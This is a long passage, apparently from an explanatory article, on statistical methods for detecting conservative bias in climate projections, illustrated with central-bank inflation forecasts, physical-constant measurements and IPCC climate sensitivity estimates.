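Even if the errors are independent, the t-test could easily miss the bias of a forecaster who lowers every projection by 17%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the test would reliably detect a bias only if scientists had projected almost no warming.

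Dependence also causes false alarms. If unbiased errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, every count of underestimates from 0 to 17 is equally likely. The probability of 13 or more is then 5/18, or 28%, instead of the 2.5% for independent errors. An evaluator who ignored the correlation could easily mistake a chance error shared by the projections for a conservative bias.

Nobody knows the true correlation. It may well be lower than 0.5, because a correlation that high would typically put the average error of unbiased forecasters tens of percent away from zero, and the actual average is within about 7% of zero. But a real bias and a natural swing could also have cancelled each other.

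A simple precaution is to group projections that share a model or a climate sensitivity and count each group once, which leaves about ten groups. With ten groups, a sign test is significant only if at least nine are too low. If each group had a 70% chance of being too low, the test would detect the bias only 15% of the time. The groups would still not be fully independent, because they are all compared with the same Earth's temperatures.

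### Allowing for overlapping years

If a centre issues a forecast every year of the average warming rate over the next ten years, consecutive forecasts share nine years. If the errors come from independent yearly noise, the errors of forecasts issued k years apart have a correlation of 1 − k/10, for k up to 10, and 40 forecasts carry about as much information as four non-overlapping ones.

The Newey–West correction estimates this effect from the errors themselves. Let γₖ be the covariance between errors k steps apart, with γ₀ their variance. Then the variance of the average is approximately

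[γ₀ + 2 × Σ (1 − k ÷ (L + 1)) × γₖ] ÷ n,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L, the longest gap considered. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies it to monthly data on yearly inflation, with L set to 12. The method needs a long series of similar forecasts, so it can't do much with 17 projections made at irregular intervals for periods of 17 to 41 years.

Climate researchers can instead measure how temperature varies naturally in simulations with constant forcing, as Frame and Stone did for the IPCC's 1990 projection. They could select simulated periods as long and as far apart as the real comparison periods, such as 1970–2000 and 1988–2017, and calculate the natural trend in each. Repeating this hundreds of times would show how much natural variability pushes the 17 errors in the same direction. This would account for both slow natural swings and the overlap between periods, provided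 that the models simulate natural variability realistically.

### Separating shared errors from those of single groups

Combining projections into groups discards some information, because Hansen's three scenarios tell us more about his model than one would. A hierarchical model keeps all the projections and estimates errors at several levels at once:

error = b + gⱼ + r.

Here b is the error shared by all projections, gⱼ is the additional error of group j, and r is the remaining error of a single projection. The evaluator assumes that group errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and individual errors with a standard deviation of σ. When she estimates b, a group with nⱼ projections gets a weight proportional to

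1 ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ nⱼ).

If τ and σ are both 20%, Hansen's 1988 model, which has three projections, gets 1.5 times the weight of a model with one projection. In a simple average of all the projections, it would get three times the weight.

The hierarchical model also estimates how much of a group's error is due to the group rather than chance. If the three Hansen projections were on average 20 percentage points above b, it would attribute 15 points to his climate model and the other 5 to chance. If a group had only one projection, also 20 points above b, it would attribute 10 points to the group, because a single result is less reliable.

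But b includes everything that affects all the projections, such as caution, a process that every modeller left out, a natural swing in temperature, and measurement errors. The evaluator can add separate terms for natural variability and measurement error if she has outside estimates of their size, but more projections cannot remove the uncertainty they cause. Frame and Stone's results imply that natural drift over 21 years has a standard deviation of roughly 0.12 °C. To have an 80% chance of being detected in a single period of that length, a shared bias would have to be about 0.29 °C, however many projections were tested. That is about three-quarters of the warming observed in the period they studied.

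Longer records help test for bias more than additional models do. If yearly fluctuations are independent, the uncertainty in a trend is inversely proportional to the record's length to the power 1.5, so doubling the record reduces the uncertainty by about 65%. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* reported that ten more years of data had halved the uncertainty in trends starting in 1984.

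### A protocol for testing projections

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by taking the following steps in order.

1. Fix the sample. She writes down which projections qualify before calculating any errors, and chooses one main scenario from each model. She should not choose it by its temperature. KCVS's *Climate Model Hindcasting*, an interactive web page, shows Hansen's fast-growth scenario from 1981 by default because "its temperature predictions were the closest to observations". That scenario had 454 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2017, while the slow-growth one had 412. The actual figure was 404 in 2016. Choosing by carbon dioxide would have selected the slow-growth scenario, which projected too little warming.

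2. Correct for forcing. She compares warming per unit of forcing and leaves out scenarios in which forcing stops growing, because the correction fails there. This step also matters if people act on a projection, since a warning that persuades governments to cut emissions will make its own temperatures too high. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows mathematically that even an optimal forecast can have a nonzero average error when it influences the outcome.

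3. Fix the period. The comparison should start when the projection was published and end on a date set in advance. The IPCC's 1990 projection was about 37% too warm over 1990–2017 but only 17% too warm over 1970–2016, a period that includes 20 years of temperatures its modellers could already have known.

4. Allow for measurement error. She compares air with air or mixed temperatures with mixed temperatures, and repeats the calculation for each temperature record and for many possible histories of forcing. If older models can't supply matching temperatures, she includes the 7% adjustment and its uncertainty of 5 percentage points as an error shared by all of them.

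5. Choose the test and account for dependence. Before seeing the results, she decides whether she is testing the mean or the median, in which direction, and which projections belong in the same group. She then uses simulations to find out how often unbiased projections with the same shared years and models would produce a result as extreme as hers. A one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one that most software reports, but only if the error is in the direction she named beforehand.

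6. Report the average error, its uncertainty and the smallest bias the test had an 80% chance of detecting. With the temperature errors above and a correlation of 0.1, she would report an average between about 0 and +7% before the air-and-water correction, and add that the test could easily have missed any bias smaller than 37%.

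## Testing ranges and probabilities for bias

An error of 0.05 °C per decade means little until we know how large an error the forecaster expected. If the world warmed by 0.25 °C per decade, the outcome is at the edge of a forecast range of 0.15 to 0.25 but comfortably inside a range of 0.05 to 0.35. Tests of single numbers have to estimate the normal scatter from the errors themselves, which is one reason they are so weak with 17 projections. When a forecaster publishes a range, an evaluator can compare each error with the uncertainty stated in advance, and can also detect ranges that are too narrow even when the central estimates are right on average.

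### Where the outcome falls

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that the forecaster gave to values below the one that occurred. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and y is the observed value, then

u = F(y).

Suppose a forecast of warming follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20 °C per decade and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the world warms by 0.25. That is one standard deviation above the mean, so u is 0.84. If the forecast probabilities are right, outcomes fall below the 10th percentile 10% of the time, for example, and below the median 50% of the time. Over many forecasts, the values of u then spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because u has no units, the evaluator can combine forecasts of temperature and sea level in one test.

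Using the exact values of u also makes a test more powerful. Given ten independent forecasts from the forecaster who believes 0.20 but publishes 0.166, with an honest standard deviation of 0.05, the sign test would detect her bias only 24% of the time. Converting each u into a number of standard deviations from the published centre and averaging the results would detect it 69% of the time, provided that the published standard deviation is right.

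Climate modellers usually have an ensemble, which is a collection of model runs, rather than a formula for F. The evaluator sorts the runs from coolest to warmest and notes where the observation fits. Nine runs leave ten possible places, including one below all the runs and one above them. If the real world behaves like another run, the observation has a 10% chance of falling in each place. A rank histogram is a bar chart of how often the observation falls in each place over many cases, and it should be roughly flat for a sound ensemble.

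When forecasts are too low, outcomes cluster at the high end of the forecast distribution. When ranges are too narrow, outcomes cluster at both ends, in a U shape, and when ranges are too wide, they cluster in the middle. The table shows, in rounded percentages, how these errors affect a range meant to hold the middle 66% of outcomes, when the correct forecast has a centre of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

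| Published forecast | Outcomes below the range | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| Centre too low (0.166) | 5% | 56% | 39% |
| Range half as wide as it should be | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| Range twice as wide as it should be | 3% | 94% | 3% |

Too many outcomes will fall above a forecast range if the range is centred too low or is too narrow. Counting the outcomes below the range helps tell these apart, because a low centre leaves too few there and a narrow range leaves too many. An evaluator who counts only the outcomes above the range could mistake overconfidence, which makes ranges too narrow, for a conservative bias.

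A flat histogram doesn't prove that forecasts are sound. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) repeats an old warning that a histogram pooled over many places can hide biases. It can look flat if forecasts are too low in some places and too high in others, and the ranges are also too wide. Conversely, *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) explains that small ensembles can appear overconfident even when each run is realistic. In a nine-run ensemble, an event with a 5% chance will be missing from every run 63% of the time, and simply counting runs will then give it a probability of zero.

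### Counting outcomes above a "likely" range

The IPCC often publishes only the two ends of a range, so the evaluator has to count outcomes instead of calculating u. If a "likely" range holds exactly 66% of the probability and the rest is split evenly, 17% of outcomes should land above it. The probability that five or more of ten independent outcomes do so is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.17ᵏ × 0.83¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 10, or about 1.7%.

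Four or more would do so 7% of the time, so significance at the 5% level requires at least five. The forecaster who publishes 0.166 would reach that threshold 34% of the time, compared with 69% for a test that uses exact values of u. Counting does worse because it treats a narrow miss and a huge one alike.

"Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and the IPCC does not always say how it divides the remainder. If all of the remaining 34% is above the range, five or more of ten outcomes would fall above the range 23% of the time, even if the authors made no mistakes. An uneven split is plausible for sea level because its probability distribution has a long upper tail.

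A "likely" range may also contain much more than 66% of outcomes. In 2013 the IPCC labelled the range covering the middle 90% of model temperature projections only "likely", to allow for uncertainties that the models left out. If such a range does contain 90% of outcomes, only about 5% should fall above it. Finding too few outcomes outside the range would therefore not show that the IPCC was wrong, because its wording allows a "likely" range to be wider than necessary.

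One solution is to count the outcomes that fall beyond either end of their ranges. These should make up at most 34% of the total, however the IPCC splits that probability between the two ends. With ten ranges, seven or more would have to miss to show that the ranges are too narrow, and even then the test can't show that they are too low. To test for a conservative bias, the evaluator has to assume a split before she sees the outcomes and report how much the answer depends on it. She also has to allow for shared errors, which can make ten outcomes only about as informative as two independent ones.

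### A forecast made in 1999

Scientists at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and the University of Oxford made one of the earliest temperature forecasts with a formal range. They adjusted a climate model's response by comparing its warming from 1946 to 1996 with measurements. According to Carbon Brief's *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?* (2013), they forecast that the decade to December 2012 would be about 0.25 °C warmer than the decade to August 1996. Allen, Mitchell and Stott found in *Test of a decadal climate forecast* (2013) that the forecast was right to within a few hundredths of a degree.

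The outcome was near the middle of the range, so u was about 0.5. The climate scientist James Annan liked the exercise but thought the forecasters had been "extraordinarily lucky" if their stated uncertainty was right. In *Decadal prediction stuff part 2* (2013), he noted that the range was so wide, only a very large jump in temperature could have taken the outcome outside the 90% interval. He suspected the method exaggerated the uncertainty, partly because it ignored measurements of ocean heat. The forecast also appeared in 2000, after the forecasters had seen a few more years of warming at about the right rate.

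Allen and colleagues also compared how much probability their 1999 forecast and the CMIP5 models had given to the actual outcome, and their forecast did better. Annan objected that one outcome can't show which method is better when both allowed for it. By his reading of the graph, observed warming was 0.27 °C and the CMIP5 average was 0.41 °C. Had the world warmed by 0.40 °C, which was also quite possible under the 1999 forecast, the CMIP5 models would have looked better.

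The observed warming was at about the 5th percentile of the CMIP5 range, which suggests that those models warmed too fast. Yet the observed trend over the 18 years to 2025 is above their 95th percentile. Outcomes near both ends of the range are better evidence that it is too narrow than that it is too low. But there are only two results, and they are connected, because the cool years that lowered the average for the decade to 2012 also make the later trend steeper by falling near its start.

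### Testing many places at once

Because there is only one global temperature record, researchers have also compared modelled and observed trends at many places. Van Oldenborgh, Doblas Reyes and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of regional climate model trends*, calculated where the observed trend for 1950–2011 fell among the trends from 37 CMIP5 models at each point of a global grid. In the Netherlands, 84% of the models showed less warming than was observed. That could easily be chance, because even if the models were perfect, about 5% of the map should warm faster than 95% of them predict.

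They treated each model in turn as the real world and ranked it among the others to see how uneven a histogram chance could produce. This method allows for the tendency of neighbouring places to warm together. The histogram for the observed temperature trends was no more uneven than chance could explain.

The researchers then measured local warming relative to each model's own global warming. This time the ensemble failed, because observed warming in far too many places was near the top or bottom of the range. The first histogram had been flat because the models simulated different amounts of global warming, which made the local ranges wide enough to hide errors in the regional pattern. The researchers wrote that the ranges were wide enough "for the wrong reason". Western Europe and much of the Indian Ocean had warmed faster than the models simulated, but parts of the Pacific had warmed more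 slowly. The ensemble was overconfident about where warming would occur, but the errors show no sign that modellers generally preferred the less alarming answer.

Rank histograms of today's average climate look better. In *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), Annan describes how he and a colleague tested the CMIP3 models this way and found them reasonably reliable on a global scale. The CMIP5 histograms are slightly domed, which would mean the range is a little too wide, but the dome is small enough to be due to chance. But modellers already knew today's climate when they built the models, so these results are weaker evidence about projections.

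Large ensembles of a single model isolate natural variability because their runs share the same physics and forcing and differ only in starting conditions. Ten such ensembles contain 481 runs in total. When observed global temperatures since 1850 are ranked among each ensemble's runs, only four of the ten ensembles produce histograms about as flat as a perfect model would. The largest mismatches come from models that warmed too much in recent decades. The models do not consistently exaggerate or understate natural swings in global temperature. These comparisons end around 2020, so they omit the record heat of 2023 and 2024, which would move some observations up the ranking.

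### Correcting overconfident projections

Researchers can also test a projection method by using climate models in place of the real world. Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022), in *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, did this with energy balance models, which represent the climate as three connected boxes of heat. They fitted these simple models to simulations in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, then used them to predict how much 16 full climate models would warm under a middle scenario.

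About 95% of the errors should have been within two standard deviations of zero, but many were beyond six. The simple models' uncertainty ranges were far too narrow, and the models also tended to warm too little. These problems arose because the box models lacked processes such as the loss of reflective ice and had settings that suited only the experiment used to fit them, not because the forecasters were timid.

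Sansom and colleagues corrected the forcing by an amount that could drift over time, which they estimated from the full models. They then left out each of the 13 models in turn and predicted its future from its past temperatures and the other 12 models. Nearly all the errors now fell within two standard deviations, and the ranges were about right or slightly too wide.

Applied to real temperatures, the method gave a projection of 2.2 °C for 2100, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 2.9 °C. The IPCC's usual way of combining models gave 2.6 °C, with a range of 1.8 to 3.4 °C. The probability of exceeding 2 °C in 2100 fell from 89% to 72%. In this case, treating uncertainty more carefully produced a less alarming projection. But a test that treats model output as the real world can't detect an error that all the models share.

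Observations may soon provide a check on the corrected projection, which gave almost no chance of a year above 2 °C before 2040. At its current rate, human-caused warming will reach about 1.75 °C in 2039, and an El Niño like the one that began in 2026 could then push a single year just past 2 °C.

Some newer tests use temperatures that modellers had not seen. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights 37 CMIP6 models by how well they match past temperatures and compares the combined projection with later years. Observed temperatures mostly fell inside the predicted ranges. This is encouraging, but the test covers only a few consecutive years affected by the same El Niños, so it provides very few independent outcomes.

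In *ClimateBench v2.0*, Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) propose reserving all observations since 2015 for testing, because the historical forcing in CMIP6 ends in 2014. In an idealised experiment, adding the temperatures of 2015–2025 roughly halved the variance of projected warming by 2050. They still do not rank models by their match to recent global warming, because a better model can score worse by chance on a single number. They use this comparison only to flag models that are inconsistent with the observations.

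They also ask modellers for about ten runs each. With only three runs, an observation outside the range of all three would still give a two-sided p-value of 0.5. The current simulations leave out the 2020 limits on sulphur in shipping fuel, so some of the recent warming could wrongly make the models look too conservative.

### Why the upper tail is so hard to test

The imaginary committee that kept Hausfather's central estimate of 3.3 °C for the High scenario, but ended its range at 3.8 °C instead of 4.4 °C, would be telling readers there is a 5% chance of more than 3.8 °C. If Hausfather's range is right and its upper half has roughly the shape of a normal distribution, the real chance is about 23%. Yet even if the world followed the scenario exactly, there would be only one outcome in 2100, and there is a 77% chance that it would be below 3.8 °C and the committee would appear to have been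 right.

Smaller faults are even harder to find. Suppose forecasters give a severe outcome a 5% chance when the true chance is 10%. An evaluator would need roughly 150 independent results to have an 80% chance of detecting this error, which would take 3,000 years if each result takes 20 years. A lifetime of 80 years covers four such periods, and there is a 66% chance that the severe outcome would occur in none of them. Adding more places hardly helps, because an unexpectedly high climate sensitivity would warm nearly all of them together.

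Ensembles don't provide a firm probability for the tail either. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues point out that the probability assigned to values above the highest model result is arbitrary. Two common conventions are 1/(N + 1) and 1/(2N), where N is the number of models. With 37 models, they give 2.6% and 1.4%, so the choice of formula alone can nearly halve the stated risk.

Daily weather extremes are easier to test because there are many days and places to count. Even so, Watson-Parris and colleagues use the whole historical record to test them, since a decade is too short for stable estimates. Such a test can show whether a model produces enough hot days in the present climate, but not how likely doubled carbon dioxide is to eventually warm the world by 5 °C.

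Watson-Parris and colleagues cite research in which models with an ECS above 5 °C or below 2 °C simulated ancient climates that disagreed with the geological record. This indirect evidence gives scientists a reason to keep the upper tail of temperature projections fairly thin. The highest sea-level projections can't be tested even in principle, because the IPCC did not say how likely a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 would be.

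## How to tell deliberate caution from slow learning and shared error

Suppose a scientific panel publishes three reports, and each one projects less warming than later occurs. The panel may have deliberately lowered its figures because overstating warming would harm it more than understating it. It may have revised its estimates too slowly as evidence accumulated. Or it may have accurately reported the whole field's view, which was wrong.

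The three causes tend to produce different patterns. Deliberately cautious scientists lower their forecasts more when they are less certain, so their errors should be largest where they knew least. A panel that learns slowly keeps revising its figure in the same direction. A shared error need not produce either pattern, and can leave the figure unchanged for decades until someone finds the mistake.

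The table shows how the three reports might look if the true rate of warming is 0.20 °C per decade. The shading panel believes the rate is 0.20 all along but treats overstating it as three times as bad as understating it, and the panel's uncertainty halves from one report to the next. The slow learners start at 0.10 and close half the remaining gap with each later report. The panel with the mistake believes the rate is 0.166 until someone corrects the error before the third report.

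| Report | Shading | Slow learning | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.166 |
| Second | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.166 |
| Third | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.200 |

Shading and slow learning look much alike here because both panels revise upward in shrinking steps. Evidence that moved toward less warming would distinguish them. If the slow learners had started at 0.30, they would have published 0.250, 0.225 and 0.213, all too high, while the shading panel would still have been too low.

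### Working out the costs from the errors

Economists usually test forecasts by assuming how much harm each error does to the forecaster and then asking whether she behaved sensibly. In *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) instead assumed that she behaved sensibly and worked out how harmful different errors must be to her to explain the ones she made.

The calculation is easiest if costs are proportional to the size of the error. A forecaster who considers overstating c times as bad as understating publishes a figure that has a 1/(1 + c) chance of being too high. Over many forecasts, the share that came out too high, q, should therefore be close to 1/(1 + c), which gives

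c = (1 − q) ÷ q.

If 10 of 40 forecasts were too high, q is 0.25 and c is 3. The standard error of the share is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.07.

The 95% interval for q is about 0.116 to 0.384, which gives an interval for c of about 1.6 to 7.6. Forty independent forecasts are enough to show that the losses are unequal, but too few to estimate c precisely.

If the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, q becomes the overestimates' share of the total size of all errors. The imaginary forecaster, whose beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.05 °C per decade, publishes her 25th percentile. Her overestimates miss by 0.030 on average and her underestimates by 0.055. Ten overestimates then add up to 0.30 and thirty underestimates to 1.65, so c is 1.65 ÷ 0.30 = 5.5. An evaluator who wrongly assumed squared harm would correctly infer that she fears overestimating more, but would think this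 fear nearly twice as strong as it was.

Elliott and colleagues tried the method on forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. They chose deficits because political pressure probably makes errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. For Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) overstated the current year's deficit in 15 or 17 of 20 years, depending on the country. If the harm from an error is proportional to its size, this implies that the IMF considered understating a deficit three to almost six times as bad as overstating it by the same amount. But it understated Canada's deficit in 13 of the 20 years, so a general preference for pessimistic forecasts can't fully explain the pattern.

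### Why a bias alone can't reveal its cause

The formula for c gives a value whatever caused the forecaster's errors. A record of 10 in 40 gives a c of 3 whether she was afraid of ridicule or had faulty temperature data. To test whether deliberate caution explains the record, an evaluator also needs to know what information she had when she published. Econometricians call such pieces of information instruments.

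A forecaster who sensibly shades her forecasts downward has the same chance of being too high whatever she knew beforehand. Suppose we split her 40 forecasts into two groups of 20, according to whether the previous forecast was much too low. If five in each group were too high, a c of 3 fits both. If instead one was too high after a large underestimate and nine were too high otherwise, the total is still ten, but the implied values of c are 19 and 1.2. No single attitude to error explains both groups, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so she was probably failing to learn from her mistakes.

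The formal version, called a J-test, checks whether one value of c fits all the instruments at once. Each instrument adds a condition that the errors should meet, and estimating c uses up one condition. An evaluator who has only the average error therefore has no condition left to test and can't separate bias from irrationality without further information.

The economists tested whether the deficit forecasts were sensible. When they assumed that forecasters considered predicting too high and too low equally bad, they rejected that hypothesis in 36 cases. When they allowed one error to be worse than the other, they rejected it in only seven. But they had about 20 forecasts per country, so the test was weak and would let many poor forecasters pass.

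In later work on growth forecasts, Elliott and colleagues calculated how badly the usual tests confuse the two explanations. A sensible forecaster who considers errors in one direction much worse than errors in the other can have a 90% chance of failing. Deliberate shading can also hide a real mistake. If a scientist's model warms 0.034 °C per decade too fast and she lowers her projection by the same amount, her errors average zero and the usual test doesn't detect the mistake. Elliott and colleagues found that even a mistake of 3.5 standard errors can be almost undetectable when shading offsets it.

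The result depends heavily on the choice of instruments, the information that the evaluator assumes the forecaster used. Lee and Wang (2024), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, note that six instruments can be combined in 63 ways, each of which gives a different estimate. Including information that the forecaster didn't use can distort the estimate, and including irrelevant information makes it less reliable. Their procedure uses the data to select the instruments. It showed that forecasters of US output and prices treated overestimates and underestimates as about equally bad, while the forecasts of consumption and investment suggested that forecasters considered overestimates worse. For an old climate projection, an evaluator could use the warming measured up to the year of publication as an instrument, but not what scientists later learned about aerosols.

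Comparing forecasters with different incentives also helps. Elliott and colleagues used a survey that recorded where each economist worked. They tested whether each economist's forecasts were rational, assuming that errors in either direction were equally bad. At the 10% level, none of the six academics failed, compared with one of 12 economists in industry and six of 15 in banking. We would expect this if academics have less reason to shade their forecasts. But the groups are tiny, and economists in different jobs may also differ in skill.

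Even a good set of instruments may not expose a mistake that everyone shares. An economist who forecasts every quarter soon sees her errors, so a constant bias that lasts ten years is hard to explain as an oversight. A climate scientist who makes a 30-year projection can't check it fully until late in her career. If her model leaves out a process, all her projections could be too low, and the errors could be unrelated to anything she knew at the time. The projections would then pass the J-test and look just like deliberate caution.

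### The Federal Reserve before and after Volcker

Central banks are a good place to look for deliberate caution because they forecast often and have strong views about which errors are worse. In *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, Capistrán (2008) found that the US central bank's staff generally forecast too little inflation from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too much from then until 1998.

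An earlier version of the study, *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Capistrán Carmona, 2005), found that forecasts after 1979 were too high by about half a percentage point. Other economists had found no bias because they averaged over both periods, so the errors cancelled. If the harm from an error grows with its square, the later errors imply that the Fed considered underpredicting inflation about four times as bad as overpredicting it. Before Volcker, it considered underpredicting only a third as bad, although that estimate rests on 41 quarters. The J-test did not reject rational forecasting in either period.

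Capistrán also tested whether the bank's bias grew with uncertainty, as it should if the bank was shading its forecasts. He used the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of private economists' forecasts as a rough measure of uncertainty. After 1979, the bank's year-ahead forecasts were too high by about half this gap. The bank overpredicted by more when private economists disagreed more.

He considered and rejected slow learning as an alternative explanation. If the staff had misjudged average inflation, they would have corrected the error within a few years as new data came in, but the later bias lasted almost two decades. He also argued that slow learning would not explain why the bias suddenly changed direction in 1979.

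That argument works against a forecaster learning about something fixed, but inflation rose for much of the 1970s and then fell from very high levels. A forecaster who always lagged would have guessed too low while inflation rose and too high while it fell, which is roughly what happened. Private economists may also have disagreed most while inflation was falling fast, so the link with the spread of their forecasts doesn't show whether the errors came from deliberate caution or slow learning.

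Later work gives this objection some support. In *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2020) allowed the loss from an error in forecasting inflation to depend on errors in forecasting output and unemployment. They found a second change at the end of Volcker's campaign to bring inflation down. Most of the apparent fear of underpredicting inflation came from that campaign, and in the calmer period afterwards the losses from overprediction and underprediction were about equal. They interpret this as a change in the bank's priorities. But inflation fell rapidly during the campaign, so slow learners would also have overpredicted most in those years.

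### The European Central Bank's return to target

A bias can also appear only under certain conditions. Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2024), in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, examined the European Central Bank's forecasts from 1999 to 2023. At each horizon, from the current quarter to five quarters ahead, the average error was close enough to zero to be due to chance.

They then let the average error differ depending on whether inflation was above or below a threshold when the bank made the forecast. They estimated the threshold from the data at 1.8%, about the same as other economists' estimates of the rate the bank was aiming for in practice. When inflation was above 1.8%, the bank's inflation forecasts were too low on average, by 0.10 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.37 points four quarters ahead. These averages exclude the largest errors, including those from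 the financial crisis and the pandemic. The bank evidently expected high inflation to return to its target sooner than it did.

Granziera and colleagues looked for a cause other than deliberate bias. Wrong assumptions about oil prices, interest rates and the exchange rate explained only part of the errors. Standard statistical models, given the data available at the time, tended to err in the opposite direction. Capistrán's explanation doesn't fit, because a bank that fears high inflation should overpredict it. The bank may have wanted to persuade the public that inflation would soon be under control, since people who expect low inflation ask for smaller pay rises. But the economists don't claim to have found the cause. The bank's experts use their judgement to adjust the models' results, and they may have sincerely put too much faith in their own policy.

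They also avoided a selection error by grouping the forecasts according to the inflation rate the bank could see when it made them. When they instead grouped the forecasts by the inflation that followed, the bias four quarters ahead doubled from 0.37 to 0.75 points. Even unbiased forecasts tend to look too low if we select the cases in which the outcome was high. Testing climate projections only against the fastest-warming decades or regions makes the same mistake.

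### Revisions should be unpredictable

William Nordhaus, the economist who made the 1977 temperature projection, later devised a test that doesn't require waiting for the outcome. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus 1987) considers successive forecasts of the same event, such as economic growth in a particular year. A forecast that already contains everything known should change only in response to news. Since nobody can predict news, one revision should not help predict the next.

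A slow learner breaks this rule. Let k be the fraction of the gap between her published figure and the evidence that she closes each time. Then

new revision = (1 − k) × last revision + k × change in the evidence.

If changes in the evidence are unpredictable, regressing each revision on the previous one should give a slope of 1 − k. The slow learners in the table have a k of 1/2, and each of their revisions is half as large as the last. A forecaster who uses all the evidence at once has a k of 1, so the slope is zero.

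Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to continue in the same direction. Forecasters evidently often change their minds too slowly. But a panel's average can move slowly even if each member updates quickly. If half of the panel learns of a new result this year and the other half next year, the average will move in two steps.

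Once outcomes are available, a related test can help separate slow learning from a constant bias. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed it in 2015 for economic surveys. With the shortfall defined as observation minus forecast, the regression is

shortfall = a + b × latest revision.

Slow learning makes *b* positive, because after an upward revision the forecast still has some way to rise. For the learners in the table, *b* is 1, because the remaining gap after each revision is as large as the revision itself. Deliberate shading by a constant amount and a constant shared error both make *a* positive and leave *b* at zero, so this regression can't distinguish them. Frydman notes in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable* that the test also requires forecasters not to change their methods over time, but the IPCC has changed its methods repeatedly.

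When forecasters have revised a figure only a few times, researchers can pool the revisions of several forecasts. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) does this to make Nordhaus's test more powerful. Climate researchers could pool revisions of climate sensitivity, sea level and sea ice in the same way, but they would have to account for single discoveries that change several figures at once.

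### The electron's charge and the speed of light

A well-known example of slow learning in science is the measurement of the electron's charge. In 1913 Robert Millikan measured it by watching charged oil drops move through air. He got about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, 0.6% below the modern value of 1.602. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later results had risen gradually. He said that physicists looked for errors when they got a number far above Millikan's, but were less careful when their number was close to his.

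The values that the physicist Raymond Birge recommended to his colleagues don't show the steady creep that Feynman described, which would fail Nordhaus's test. Birge recommended about 1.591 in 1929, slightly below Millikan's result, and had moved to 1.602 by 1941. One small step down and one large step up look more like a shared mistake that someone corrected, though individual laboratories may still have behaved as Feynman described in the years between.

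Physicists also know that Millikan's mistake was to use too low a figure for the viscosity of air. He needed the viscosity to work out how strongly air resists a falling drop, and from that the charge. The charge depends on viscosity to the power 1.5, so an error of 0.4% in the viscosity makes the charge 0.6% too low. In the 1930s, measurements with X-rays, which didn't depend on the viscosity of air, gave a higher charge, and new measurements of viscosity then removed most of the disagreement. Everyone who had relied on the old viscosity had the same error in their results, regardless of how cautious they were.

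Estimates of the speed of light, by contrast, got worse before they improved. Birge recommended 299,796 kilometres per second in 1929 and 299,776 in 1941, each time with a stated error of 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his earlier figure was within its stated error and his later one was too low by about four times its stated error. The revisions went down by 20 and then up by 16, the opposite of the pattern slow learning produces. Several experiments in the 1930s had agreed on the lower figure, so scientists may have been reassured by agreement between results that shared a flaw or influenced one another.

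In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of measurements of physical constants, such as the electron's charge, and found that physicists had consistently understated their uncertainty. The values of these constants are not politically contested, so scientists can evidently publish ranges that are too narrow, and stay wrong in one direction for years, even when they have no reason to fear seeming alarmist.

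### Climate sensitivity since 1979

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is the closest thing climate science has to a physical constant with a long published record. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The panel relied mainly on two climate models, with sensitivities of about 2 °C and 4 °C, and allowed roughly another half a degree on each side. The IPCC has reassessed the figure in each of its main reports.

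| Assessment | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Charney 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| IPCC 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| IPCC 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 |

Over 42 years, the best estimate fell by half a degree, stayed there, rose by half a degree and stayed there again, so it ended where it started rather than drifting upward. Multiplying each revision by the next gives zero every time, so there is no sign that a revision in one direction made another in the same direction more likely.

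The lower end of the range rose by one degree, but not steadily. The IPCC raised it from 1.5 to 2 °C in 2007, lowered it back to 1.5 °C in 2013 and raised it to 2.5 °C in 2021. The 2013 cut partly reflected studies of recent warming, which had been slow at the time. If anything, the IPCC reacted too much to recent temperatures, which is the opposite of slow learning. The upper end changed only once, falling to 4 °C in 2021. The IPCC's sea-level projections have also gone both up and down.

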